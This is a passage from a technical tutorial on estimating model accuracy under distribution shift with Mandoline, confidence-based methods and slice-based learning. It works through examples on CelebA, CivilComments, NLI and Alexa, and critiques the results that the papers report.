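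weight of x = (frequency of x in the target) / (frequency of x in the source)

predicted accuracy = (sum of the weights of the source examples the model gets right) / (number of source examples)

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Mandoline*, give an example with CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. (This Chen is a different person from the Chens of slice-based learning and the lending study.) A neural network sorts the faces into male and female. The researchers divided the photographs so that 1% of the source images were blurry, compared with 30% of the target images. The network was right on 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones. Blurry source images therefore get a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30, and sharp ones get 0.70/0.99 = 0.71. With 20,000 source images, the calculation looks like this:

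| | Source images | Right answers | Weight | Weighted right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry | 200 | 182 | 30 | 5,460 |
| Sharp | 19,800 | 19,305 | 0.71 | 13,650 |
| Total | 20,000 | 19,487 | | 19,110 |

The network's accuracy is 97.4% on the source data, and its predicted accuracy on the target data is 19,110/20,000, or 95.6%. Large weights make such a prediction less certain. The 200 blurry images account for almost all the sampling error, and the margin of error is about 1.2 points either way, even though the source has 20,000 images.

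### Why weighting on raw features fails

The example works because blur is a single yes-or-no property. Without such a property, a developer would have to work out how common each photograph is, which can't be done by counting because no photograph occurs twice. A common alternative is to train a second classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If this classifier estimates that an example is four times as likely to come from the target as from the source, the example gets a weight proportional to 4.

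Irrelevant differences between the source and target data can make this method fail. Suppose the camera that took the target images prints the date in a corner, and no source image has a date. No source image then resembles a target image, so the correct weight for each is zero. The predicted accuracy is also zero, although the date doesn't affect the network. In a simulation by Chen, Goel and colleagues, every target example had such a mark, but only a few source examples did. The second classifier gave those few examples very large weights, and the resulting accuracy estimates were worse than the unadjusted source accuracy.

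The other difficulty is having too many features. In another simulation, the researchers added random numbers as extra features to each of 1,000 source examples. With about 1,000 random numbers per example, the second classifier could memorise which dataset each example came from, and its weights gave no better an estimate than the uncorrected source accuracy. Weighting on only the one property that mattered reduced the error to about 6% of its original size.

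### How Mandoline works

The Mandoline method weights source examples using the output of slicing functions instead of the examples' raw features. It divides the properties of an example into four kinds, labeled g, h, a and b.

| Property | Differs between source and target | Affects accuracy | Has a slicing function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | Yes | Yes | Yes | Blur |
| h | Yes | Yes | No | Poor lighting that nobody thought of |
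| a | Yes | No | Not needed | The printed date |
| b | No | Possibly | Not needed | Hair colour |

Chen, Goel and colleagues prove that weighting on g and h together gives the right target accuracy, so a and b can be left out. They assume that the right answer for a given input is the same in both datasets, and that every combination of g in the target also occurs in the source. Since nobody has written functions for h, Mandoline weights on g alone.

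The simplest way to do this is to divide the target share of each combination of slices by its source share. But eight slicing functions can produce 256 combinations, many of them too rare for a reliable ratio. Mandoline therefore uses a graphical model, a formula that describes how several variables depend on one another. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be true membership of each slice and λ₁, λ₂ and so on the functions' answers, with −1 for "no" instead of 0. In both datasets, the probability of any set of values is

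p(s, λ) = (1/Z) × exp[Σ αᵢsᵢ + Σ βᵢsᵢλᵢ + Σ γᵢⱼλᵢλⱼ]

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. αᵢ controls how common each slice is, and βᵢ controls how closely each function matches its slice. Each γᵢⱼ links two functions that tend to give the same answer, for example because they search for similar words. The user chooses which functions to link, and each function can be linked to only one other.

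For a function without a link, this formula implies equal accuracy on members and non-members of the slice. Keyword rules for rare slices are seldom equally accurate on both. The user can account for this in the correction matrices described below, which don't have to match the formula.

Under the model, the weight for a set of true memberships has the form

w(s) = exp(δ·φ(s)) / (average of exp(δ·φ(s)) over the source)

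Here φ(s) lists the memberships sᵢ and the product sᵢsⱼ for each linked pair. Mandoline must find δ, which has one number for each item on that list. With eight functions and four links, δ has 12 numbers, compared with 256 ratios otherwise. For CelebA, with one perfect function, δ is 1.87. The exponential is then 6.51 for a blurry image and 0.154 for a sharp one, and its average over the source is 0.217. Dividing by that average gives the weights of 30 and 0.71.

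Because the functions make mistakes, the user also supplies a correction matrix for each function in each dataset. It contains the probability that an example truly belongs to the slice, given the function's answer. In the terms used for slices, these are p and 1 − p for flagged examples, and q and 1 − q for unflagged ones. The source and target need separate matrices because p and q change when the slice becomes more common. Mandoline chooses δ to make this quantity as large as possible:

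(average over target examples of E[δ·φ(s) | λ(x)]) − log(sum over source examples of E[exp(δ·φ(s)) | λ(x)])

E[… | λ(x)] means an average over the possible true memberships, using the matrix probabilities. At the best δ, each slice has the same estimated share in the weighted source data as in the target, and the products for linked pairs have the same average. The whole procedure has five steps:

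1. Split the source data into two halves.
2. Build the list φ from the slices and the chosen links.
3. Find δ from the first half and the target data.
4. Turn δ into a weight for every combination of true memberships.
5. Give each example in the second half the average weight for its function answers, then calculate the weighted accuracy.

### A blur detector that makes mistakes

Suppose the developer has no annotations for blur and uses a detector that flags 90% of blurry images and 10% of sharp ones, in both datasets. It flags 10.8% of the source images and 34% of the target images. Weighting on its answers gives flagged images a weight of 0.34/0.108 = 3.15 and unflagged images 0.66/0.892 = 0.74. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the network's, the network is right on 96.96% of the flagged source images and 97.49% of the others. The prediction is

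0.34 × 0.9696 + 0.66 × 0.9749 = 0.973

The predicted accuracy of 97.3% is barely closer to the true accuracy of 95.6% than the uncorrected estimate of 97.4% is. Blurry images are so rare in the source that only one in twelve flagged images is blurry, and accuracy on flagged images hardly differs from accuracy on the rest.

In general, when the function has the same error rates in both datasets and its errors are unrelated to the model's, weighting on its answers predicts only part of the true change in accuracy:

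share of the change predicted = (recall − false-positive rate) × (p − q)

The values of p and q come from the source data. The share is about 7% (0.80 × 0.082) for the blur detector and 43% (0.59 × 0.73) for the original pattern for "muslim" and "islam". With that pattern, the developer would predict an accuracy of 0.921 instead of 0.90 on the new site where the religion's share is 20%.

Correction matrices might seem to be the answer, but here they change nothing. Suppose the developer supplies perfectly accurate ones. Mandoline then works out that 30% of the target images are blurry, and finds the right weights of 30 for blurry images and 0.71 for sharp ones. But it still can't tell which source images are blurry, so it gives each flagged image an average of the two weights:

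0.083 × 30 + 0.917 × 0.71 = 3.15

This is the weight that the flagged shares gave without any correction. The unflagged images also get 0.74 again, so the prediction stays at 97.3%. It is no coincidence. By Bayes' rule, if the detector has the same error rates in both datasets, averaging the correct weights over true membership always gives

(share of target examples with this answer) / (share of source examples with this answer)

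Correction can matter when the error rates differ between the source and target datasets, for example because the detector mistakes a new camera's grain for blur. In a simulation with two linked functions, Chen, Goel and colleagues found that correction helped when the functions were neither very good nor useless. They drew the strength of the link separately for each dataset, so the functions made different patterns of mistakes in the two.

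For the blur detector, the developer needs separate accuracies for blurry and sharp images. Inverting the mixture, as for a single dataset, recovers 91% and 97.5% on average. The target share comes from the detector's error rates:

(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30

Together these give the right prediction, 95.6%, but with 20,000 source images the margin of error is about 2.7 points either way. The developer could instead look through the 2,160 flagged source images and pick out the 180 that are really blurry. If the network does as well on the blurry images the detector misses as on those it catches, this cuts the margin to about 1.3 points. This check requires no labels for the target data.

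### The error bound

Chen, Goel and colleagues also give an upper limit on Mandoline's error, which holds with probability 1 − ε:

error ≤ H + r × M × Σ[ηₜ/(1 − ηₜ′) + ηₛ/(1 − ηₛ′)] + M̂ × (c + 1) × √(ln(4/ε)/n)

H measures hidden shift. Within each combination of slices, it adds up the differences between the source and target shares of the hidden properties h, then averages the totals over the target. Suppose 30% of the target images are blurry, and half of those are badly blurred, compared with 10% of the blurry source images. H is then 0.30 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.24, so the error could be as large as 24 points. If the network's accuracy is 0.73 on badly blurred images and 0.93 on slightly blurred ones, the actual error is only 2.4 points, because the two accuracies differ by 20 points, far less than the maximum of 100.

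The part with η accounts for errors in the correction matrices. For each function whose matrices are wrong, ηₜ and ηₜ′ are the largest and smallest relative errors of any entry in its target matrix, and ηₛ and ηₛ′ are the same for its source matrix. M is the largest correct weight, and r is the product of (1 + ηₜ)/(1 − ηₛ′) over the same functions. In the CelebA example, M is 30. If the worst entry in each matrix is off by 10% and the best is exact, this part comes to 1.1 × 30 × 0.2 = 6.6. An accuracy estimate can't be off by more than 1, so the bound gives no information in this case.

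The remaining part accounts for sampling error. M̂ is the largest weight that Mandoline estimates, n is the number of source examples, and c is a constant that depends on the source data and the performance measure. With 20,000 source images, M̂ = 30 and ε = 0.05, the sampling-error part is at least 0.44. Reducing it to one percentage point would take more than 39 million source images. The bound correctly includes large weights, poor matrices and unmodelled changes as sources of error, but a developer can't use it as a margin of error.

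The proof, in the paper's appendix B, also depends on how the model's performance is distributed. It requires a score between 0 and 1 for each example, which accuracy satisfies. It also makes the much stronger assumption that errors in the weights change the prediction by at most c times the error in the average weight. Mandoline's weights and the correct weights both average about 1 over the source, so the proof treats the difference between their averages as sampling error that disappears with more data.

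The blur detector breaks this condition. With exact matrices and no hidden shift, the bound falls towards zero as the datasets grow, while the real error stays at 1.8 points. The condition would hold if the network did equally well on truly blurry and truly sharp images that get the same answer from the detector. Weighting examples by their probability of slice membership within a single dataset relies on the same assumption.

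Even a perfect slicing function doesn't fully remove the problem. If a small target sample happens to be 20% blurry instead of 30%, the weights become 20 and 0.81. They still average 1, but the prediction rises to 96.2%. With one slice, the error is the slice gap times the error in the slice's share, so you can easily estimate it without the bound.

### Results on real data

Chen, Goel and colleagues first published Mandoline in 2021. Besides CelebA, they tested it on CivilComments with a toxicity classifier, and created three target sets by keeping different proportions of the comments about eight groups. One version of Mandoline used crowdworkers' notes on which groups each comment mentions. Another used keyword rules, such as flagging "male", "man" or "men". These rules had an average F1 of 0.9 against the crowdworkers' notes.

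A harder test used results on SNLI to predict performance on MNLI. Both are textual entailment datasets, but MNLI contains a much wider variety of writing. The nine slicing functions used only the tested model's output. Three recorded which of the three possible answers the model gave, and six sorted examples by entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the answers. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

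| Task | Slicing functions | Source accuracy, unweighted | Best method on raw features | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, larger network | Annotations for blur | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| CivilComments | Annotations for eight groups | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| CivilComments | Keyword rules for the groups | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| SNLI to MNLI, eight models | Model's answers and entropy | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

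On CivilComments, weighting on raw features did best, so slicing functions are not always necessary. The keyword rules did as well as the annotations, but three target sets are too few to distinguish 0.10 from 0.12. The rules were also far more accurate than the blur detector. If a slice is rare and its slicing function has precision and recall of 0.9, weighting would predict about 80% of a change in accuracy.

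On MNLI, Mandoline was most useful for models that scored much lower there than on SNLI. One model scored 89.5% on SNLI and 73.9% on MNLI. Mandoline predicted an MNLI score of 79.9%, while the classifier trained on raw features predicted a rise to 91.8%. Mandoline's largest error across the eight models was 5.9 points, compared with 14.6 for the best of the other weighting methods.

The experiments on CelebA, CivilComments and MNLI didn't use correction matrices, so they don't test them. The graphical model made little difference to the results. Simply dividing each slice combination's target share by its source share gave average errors of 0.09 points with the CivilComments annotations and 0.14 with the keyword rules. On MNLI, the largest error was the same as Mandoline's. For a developer with a few slices and plenty of data, this simple ratio seems good enough.

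The choice of slices mattered more. HANS is a collection of sentence pairs for catching models that judge entailment by shared words. When a hypothesis uses only words from its premise, it almost always follows from the premise in SNLI, but only half the time in HANS. SNLI had so few counterexamples that the researchers moved 300 HANS pairs into the source data. They then predicted accuracy on the rest of HANS using more and more slicing functions.

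| Slicing functions | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Shared words | 16.9 |
| + rough signs that the hypothesis doesn't follow | 11.8 |
| + sentence structure | 6.9 |
| + the tested model's entropy | 5.9 |
| + a classifier that tells source from target | 0.6 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks. The added classifier separated the 300 HANS pairs perfectly from SNLI, so Mandoline could give nearly all the weight to labelled examples from the target collection. This is close to measuring accuracy directly on 300 target examples, which typically gives an error of about two points, so the error of 0.6 was probably partly luck. The earlier rows are a better guide to what hand-written functions can do, and an error of 5.9 points is still large.

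### When the right answers change

Reweighting assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same. Suppose the new site's moderators count mockery of religion as toxic, and the old site's did not. The classifier's accuracy could drop sharply without any change in the comments, and no method that uses only unlabelled comments could detect the drop.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without restrictions on the classifier, unlabelled target data determine its accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift also determine how likely each label is for each input. Two common assumptions about the shift can imply different accuracies for the same data.

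For example, a crude classifier might mark a comment as toxic whenever it contains a swear word. On the old site, 10% of comments are toxic, and swear words appear in half of the toxic comments and 10% of the harmless ones. So 14% of all comments there contain a swear word, and the classifier's accuracy is 86%. On the new site, 30% of comments contain a swear word.

If people on the new site swear more, but a comment with a swear word is as likely to be toxic as before, the predicted accuracy is 0.77. Mandoline makes this assumption, which statisticians call covariate shift. If instead toxic comments are more common, but swear words still appear in half of them and in 10% of harmless comments, then half of the new site's comments are toxic and the predicted accuracy is 0.70. This is called label shift. *SEES*, a method from *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates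 and Labels Shift* (2022), allows both to change, but assumes that only a few features are involved.

A software fault can break the assumption too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Customers who rarely listen are more likely to cancel. The researchers created one target set with more inactive customers and another in which a database fault recorded zero activity for a random half of all customers. Both sets contain more customers with low recorded activity, but the fault doesn't make anyone more likely to cancel. The table shows how far each method's prediction was from the model's actual F1.

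| Change in the target data | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| More inactive customers | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Importance weighting estimated performance almost exactly when the customers changed, but did worse than making no adjustment when a fault made the records wrong. It treated active customers with missing records like source customers who really had stopped listening. A slicing function for "no activity this month" would cause the same error. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the data pipeline for known faults, reproducing them on the labelled source data, and adjusting for changes in the population at the same time. A developer who uses slicing functions should at least check whether a change in how the data are recorded explains a rise in flagged examples.

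### Predicting accuracy from the model's confidence

A developer who doesn't know what has changed can predict the error rate from the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error rate. The predicted error rate on the target data is the share of target examples below the same threshold.

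The toxicity classifier is wrong on 625 of 10,000 source comments. Suppose exactly 625 source comments have a confidence below 0.71. If 1,000 of 10,000 comments on the new site fall below 0.71, ATC predicts an accuracy of 0.90. ATC assumes that the number of comments below 0.71 still equals the number of errors on the new site, but the comments below 0.71 don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong.

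Garg and colleagues compared ATC with a reduced version of Mandoline that sliced the data only by the model's confidence. They had no information about how the data had changed, so they couldn't write slicing functions for the change. On a version of CivilComments, ATC's average error was 7.1 points and the reduced Mandoline's was 10.8. ATC also did better on most of their image datasets. ATC's predictions were less accurate when the target images came from subgroups that were missing from the source. In one test with 17 classes of animals, its error rose from 4.2 points with the same subgroups to 11.4 with new ones, while the reduced Mandoline's rose from 11.1 to 27.0.

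Later methods are more accurate on average. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several on 18 groups of image tests.

| Method | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Reduced Mandoline, one confidence slicing | 13.8 |
| ATC | 8.5 |
| COTT | 6.7 |
| FRAP | 6.5 |

COTT measures how much the model's predicted probabilities would have to change to match the mix of classes in the source data. FRAP, the researchers' own method, also uses an outside model such as CLIP to classify each image, and checks how well the tested model agrees with a blend of the two models' predictions. FRAP did best on only six of the 18 groups. On handwritten digits its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for averaging the tested model's confidence, so using an outside model can also make the performance estimate worse.

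Neither comparison tests slicing functions written for an expected change. Both show that confidence methods are better than weighting on confidence alone, but not that these methods would beat weighting on blur when blur is what changed. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), which predicts how often a model's set of likely answers leaves out the right one, suggests that the type of change matters. ATC was more accurate than importance weighting in all 12 groups of one comparison. In another, the researchers changed only the mix of inputs, and weighting was more accurate in all 12 settings. When they made hard examples more common in this second comparison, ATC overstated the rate of missed answers by 21 and 46 percentage points in two of the settings.

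Confidence can also be too high. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that confidence methods tended to understate a radar detector's error rate after conditions changed. This is a particular danger for slices where the model is confidently wrong. If the toxicity classifier has learned to treat "muslim" as a sign of toxicity, it may be very confident when it marks a harmless comment about Muslims as toxic. If such comments became more common, its accuracy would fall without a drop in its confidence. Weighting on a slicing function that picks out these comments would predict at least part of the fall in accuracy.

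Rare classes cause a similar problem. A model trained mostly on harmless comments tends to be too confident when it calls a comment harmless and not confident enough when it calls one toxic. Adjusting all its probabilities in the same way can correct its average confidence but leave its confidence in each class wrong. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust confidence separately for each class, which also lets them predict recall, precision and F1. They also average several measures of confidence, and the two changes together cut the error in their performance estimates by 43% on real-world classification tasks.

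For tabular data, a program can also write the slicing functions. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) sorts the values in each column, and the model's predictions, into ten bands, then weights the source data so that every band has the same share as in the target. The weights have the same exponential form as Mandoline's, but without the correction for noise. The researchers report errors 30% to 70% smaller than those of earlier methods. They also note that when only the size of one subgroup changes, matching that subgroup's share is enough, provided that the model's error rate is roughly constant within the subgroup and roughly constant outside it. The CelebA example meets this condition if all blurry images are about equally hard.

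Importance weighting is also used to evaluate language models. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a model's score on a new set of prompts by reweighting its results on old ones. The old prompts must include every kind of prompt in the new set. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) calculates scores for the mix of prompts a model will receive in use. Both methods assume the model will do as well on each kind of prompt as it did before.

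Once the new site is running, the developer can check the prediction by labelling a random sample of its comments. If the classifier is right on 180 out of 200, its accuracy is 0.90, with a margin of error of about four points. That margin is too wide to separate the correct prediction of 0.90 from the keyword pattern's 0.921, but the developer could still detect a failure as large as the 16-point drop from SNLI to MNLI. The developer can also compare the sample's accuracy on flagged and unflagged comments with the source figures. A clear difference would mean that something has changed within the slices, which reweighting can't correct.

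## Training a model with slicing functions

After finding that the toxicity classifier does badly on comments about a religion, the developer needs to improve it there without making it worse elsewhere. Chen and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2019 called slice-based learning, which keeps one model and adds some extra weights for each slice. The slicing functions determine which training examples those weights learn from. Training a separate model for each slice would also work, but a product with hundreds of slices would then need hundreds of large models.

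### The parts of the model

Most of the model is its backbone, an ordinary neural network that turns each example into a list of numbers, z. For text, Chen and colleagues used BERT, a language model from Google. Each slice has a membership head, which computes a score q from z. A high q means the example probably belongs to the slice. During training, this head learns to predict the slicing function's answer, λ(x).

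Each slice also has its own representation r, a second list of numbers that a linear formula computes from z. A prediction head turns r into a score p for the task. For the toxicity classifier, a positive p means toxic and a negative p means harmless. All slices share this head, but the formula for each slice's r is trained only on the examples its function flags. An additional slice, the base slice, contains every example and has its own q, r and p.

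Both scores are logits, which convert to probabilities by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 means a probability of 0.50, and a score of 2 means 0.88. To combine the slices, the model gives each one a weight:

weights = Softmax(Q + |P|)

Q and P are the lists of membership and prediction scores, and |P| ignores the signs, so it measures confidence in either answer. Softmax raises e to the power of each sum and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to 1. The model averages the representations with these weights, and a final head turns the average into the model's answer.

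Take a harmless comment that mentions Muslims, and suppose the developer has written functions for two slices, comments about the religion and long comments. The scores might be as follows:

| | Religion | Long comments | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership score, q | 2.0 | −3.0 | 4.0 |
| Prediction score, p | −3.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| q plus the size of p | 5.5 | −2.5 | 4.8 |
| e to that power | 244.7 | 0.08 | 121.5 |
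| Weight | 0.668 | 0.0002 | 0.332 |

The base slice alone would call the comment toxic, with a probability of 0.69. If the final head used the same linear formula as the shared head, its score would be

0.668 × (−3.5) + 0.0002 × 0.5 + 0.332 × 0.8 = −2.07

That is a probability of 0.11, so the model would correctly call the comment harmless.

Adding the two scores lets a confident prediction outweigh a low membership score. If the prediction score for long comments were 9 instead of 0.5, that slice would get a weight of 0.52, even though its membership score indicates that the comment almost certainly isn't long. This is a drawback because a representation that learned only from long comments may produce confident but wrong predictions for short ones.

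The open-source library uses a different formula from the published one, so anyone who tries the method with it is testing a somewhat different model. In a question on GitHub, the user phihung quoted library code that multiplies the membership score by the probability of the positive class, here "toxic". A maintainer replied that confidence means the size of the logit, which describes the published formula but not the code. The code gives a confidence score near zero to a slice whose prediction is strongly "harmless". If membership is also a probability and no other scaling applies, the religion slice's weight in the example drops from 0.67 to 0.25, and the base slice has the largest weight, 0.49.

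### The training loss

Training adjusts all the parts together by reducing the sum of three losses:

total loss = final loss + membership loss + slice prediction loss

Each loss uses cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. The final loss measures the final head's prediction against the correct task label. The membership loss adds up the penalties for predicting each slicing function's output. The slice prediction loss adds up the penalties for each slice's own prediction, counting only slices whose function flagged the example.

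For the comment in the example, the religion function returns 1 and the long-comment function returns 0. The final loss is 0.12. The membership loss is 0.13 + 0.05 + 0.02, which comes to 0.19 because the terms shown are rounded. The slice prediction loss is 0.03 for the religion slice and 1.17 for the base slice, whose prediction favoured the wrong answer. The long-comment slice adds nothing to this loss. The total is 1.51, most of it from the base slice, so training on this comment would mostly push that slice's prediction towards "harmless".

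### Running the model without the functions

After training, the membership heads estimate which slices a new example belongs to, so the model can make predictions without the slicing functions. A function can therefore be too slow for live use, like the bus detector, or use information that won't be available later, such as private records or the correct answer. The developer still needs a slicing function, or hand labels, to measure the slice on new data.

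The membership heads also learn the slicing functions' mistakes. Ré and colleagues say that learning membership lets a slice extend to new examples, which can happen if the backbone represents a comment about Ramadan much like a comment that says "Muslim". But the training target for the Ramadan comment is still 0 if the pattern doesn't match it. A language model can easily detect the words "muslim" and "islam", and the membership loss is lowest when it copies the pattern exactly. A head trained on a keyword rule may well end up with the same poor recall as the rule.

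### Tests on artificial data

Chen and colleagues first tried the method by training a model to sort points in a plane into two classes. A straight line could separate over 95% of the points. They bent the boundary between the classes in two small places, treated each bend as a slice and wrote an imperfect slicing function for each.

| Method | Overall F1 | Slice 1 | Slice 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.6 | 52.9 | 68.8 |
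| Data programming | 96.9 | 44.1 | 43.8 |
| Extra prediction head per slice | 96.7 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Separate model per slice | 98.5 | 88.2 | 87.5 |
| Slice-based learning | 97.9 | 91.2 | 81.3 |

Slice-based learning performed nearly as well as a separate model for each slice, with about half as many parameters. Its average gain over the ordinary network on the two slices was 25.4 points. The paper's text gives this average as 38.2, which is the gain on slice 1 alone.

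The slices were also tiny. All the slice 1 scores are multiples of 1/34 and all the slice 2 scores are multiples of 1/16, which suggests 34 and 16 test points. If so, the gain on slice 1 is thirteen more right answers, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the gain on slice 2 is only two, which could easily be chance.

In another artificial test, with four slices, the researchers changed how the model weights them.

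| Weights based on | Overall F1 | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | 77.1 | 57.1 | 68.6 | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Membership only | 78.1 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 76.4 | 78.6 |
| Confidence only | 79.3 | 61.1 | 69.2 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Both | 82.7 | 66.7 | 77.4 | 89.1 | 66.7 |

Using both scores gave the best overall result and the best result on three slices, but the worst result on slice 4. Chen and colleagues describe this version as the most consistent across slices, but the last column doesn't support that description.

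They also tested noisy slicing functions. With 40% noise, the membership head gave low probabilities to the wrongly flagged points. With 80% noise, it gave all points about the same probability, effectively ignoring the function. This is sensible for random noise, which has no pattern to learn. But a keyword rule's mistakes do have a pattern, because it misses the same kinds of comment every time, so the test is weak evidence of how the head would handle them. The test also shows only the head's probabilities, not whether the final answers stayed accurate.

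### Results on text and video

The main experiments used three datasets. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical; in RTE, whether one text entails another; and in a set of driving videos, whether each frame contains a cyclist. The scores are Matthews correlation for CoLA and F1 for the other two, all multiplied by 100. A Matthews correlation of 0 means random guessing, and 100 means perfect answers. Each overall score is an average of five training runs, followed by the standard deviation, and each slice gain is an average over all the slices.

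| Method | CoLA | Slice gain | RTE | Slice gain | Cyclists | Slice gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 57.8 ± 1.3 | | 67.0 ± 1.6 | | 39.4 ± 5.4 | |
| Extra head per slice | 57.4 ± 2.1 | 1.1 | 67.9 ± 1.8 | 2.9 | 37.4 ± 3.6 | −0.7 |
| Extra heads, tuned by hand | 57.9 ± 1.2 | 0.4 | 69.4 ± 1.8 | 4.2 | 36.9 ± 4.2 | −1.7 |
| Separate model per slice | 57.2 ± 0.9 | 1.3 | 69.2 ± 1.5 | 3.9 | Out of memory | |
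| Slice-based learning | 58.3 ± 0.7 | 2.5 | 69.5 ± 0.8 | 4.6 | 40.9 ± 3.9 | 2.3 |

Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract improvements of up to 4.6 F1 overall and up to 19.0 points on slices. But the 4.6 is the average slice gain on RTE, where the overall gain was 2.5. The 19.0 is the largest gain on any CoLA slice, measured in Matthews correlation. Their introduction similarly gives 2.3 as the overall gain on cyclists, but their table lists 1.5.

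Only the overall gain on RTE is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. The RTE test set has 275 sentence pairs, so the 2.5-point gain is roughly seven pairs. Tuning the extra heads by hand did almost as well. On CoLA the overall gain is 0.5, less than one standard deviation of either method. The cyclist result is weaker still, because all the test frames come from a single video clip. The largest gains were on frames with a bench or a bus, which may come from only a few moments of the clip.

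The 19-point gain on CoLA is also the largest among 11 slices. If the true gain on every slice were 2.5 points and chance added an independent error of about 8 points to each, the largest of the 11 measured gains would still average about 15 points. The researchers say that the model overfitted on the slice with the worst result, sentences that end with an adverb.

They also worked with practitioners to enter a slice-aware model in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. It scored 2.7 points higher overall than earlier entries built on the same version of BERT. This comparison is less controlled than the others, because the earlier entries may have differed from the model in ways other than the slices.

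It is unclear how many parameters the method adds. According to the paper's text, each slice adds 7% to BERT's parameter count, but the table gives a total increase of 12% for CoLA, and the appendix lists 11 slicing functions for that task. Using a separate copy of the model for each slice would add 100% per slice.

### What the slice gains measure

Chen and colleagues almost certainly measured their published gains on the examples each function flagged rather than on hand-checked slice members, though they don't say which they used. They mention "ground truth slices" when explaining how they split the data, but don't describe labelling membership by hand. Their appendix names the slices after the functions, for example "common negation". According to Snorkel's documentation, the scoring method in the open-source version takes each example's slice labels from the table of function outputs.

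A slice's score is measured on the sentences its function flags, including any that don't belong to the slice. This hardly matters for a function that checks sentence length, but it matters a lot for one like the function that looks for the letters "or". Suppose a function flags 100 sentences and only 20 belong to the slice. A 10-point gain in accuracy means ten more right answers, and all ten could be among the 80 sentences that don't belong. The score also leaves out every member of the slice that the function misses.

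Training a model with a slicing function makes it even harder to test the model fairly with the same function. If a developer collects extra training data with a keyword rule, for example, the model should improve most on the examples that rule selects. A fair test therefore needs some hand-checked members of the subgroup or a second function that uses different evidence.

### Labeling functions as slicing functions

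Chen and colleagues also reused the labeling functions from two data-programming projects as slicing functions. Each function's outputs still contributed to the training labels, but the function also defined a slice. The researchers wanted the final model to use the text to learn where each function could be trusted.

On Spouses, where the task is to find married couples in news articles, F1 rose from 41.9 to 42.8. On CDR, where the task is to decide whether medical abstracts say that a chemical causes a disease, it rose from 56.4 to 57.7. Gains on individual slices reached 15.9 points. The paper reports no spread for these results, so the overall gains of about one point could be due to chance. The slice-aware model was also larger, and its extra capacity might have raised the scores whatever slicing functions were used.

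### Random slices

Penha and Hauff tested that possibility in *Slice-Aware Neural Ranking* (2020), using models that rank candidate responses to a question. They wrote slicing functions for cases that earlier research had found difficult, such as long questions or responses that share few words with the question. They then trained the same architecture with ten random slices, each containing half of the training data. The scores are mean average precision, which is 1 if the model always ranks the right responses first.

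| Dataset | Ordinary model | Random slices | Written functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE | 0.850 | 0.877 | 0.883 |
| MANtIS | 0.684 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| MSDialog | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.818 |
| Quora | 0.819 | 0.837 | 0.840 |

Random slices improved the score by an average of 0.015 across the four datasets, while the written functions improved it by 0.012. Penha and Hauff suggest that part of the benefit comes from ensemble learning, in which several predictors trained on different parts of the data make fewer mistakes together than one does alone. The additional parameters may also help. On MANtIS, for example, the model grew from 110 million parameters to 116 million.

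They still conclude that good functions are worth writing, because gains on slices were significantly higher with the written functions on ANTIQUE and Quora. But the advantage on ANTIQUE was small, with an average slice gain of 0.035, compared with 0.028 for random slices, which carry no information. Chen's team had controlled for some of the added capacity by comparing their method with models that also have an extra head for each slice, but they never tried random slices.

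Penha and Hauff also looked for properties of a slice that correlate with a larger gain. Neither the slice's size nor the model's accuracy at predicting membership had a significant correlation. Only the ordinary model's score on the slice did, and they recommend writing functions for that model's failures. Some of this correlation is automatic, though, because the gain is the new score minus the old one. A slice on which the ordinary model scored low by chance will tend to show a larger gain.

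### Use at Amazon and Apple

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2021) applied slice-based learning to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in *Handling Long-Tail Queries with Slice-Aware Conversational Systems*. Their model decides which application should handle a request. They made slices of 20 rare kinds of request, such as buying a book, using functions that read the type of request from a recorded field. They measured how often the model's choice matched the existing system's.

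The gain on the rare requests was about 0.1 percentage points, which Wang and colleagues consider significant given Alexa's volume of traffic. They also tried upsampling, which repeats rare examples in the training data. Upsampling lowered the score on 12 of the 20 kinds of request, by an average of 2.4 points, while slice-based learning lowered it on five, by an average of 0.2. The 2.4-point average depends heavily on one very rare kind, whose score fell by 21 points. The published percentages for that kind fit a test set of 33 requests, of which the model got seven fewer right with upsampling.

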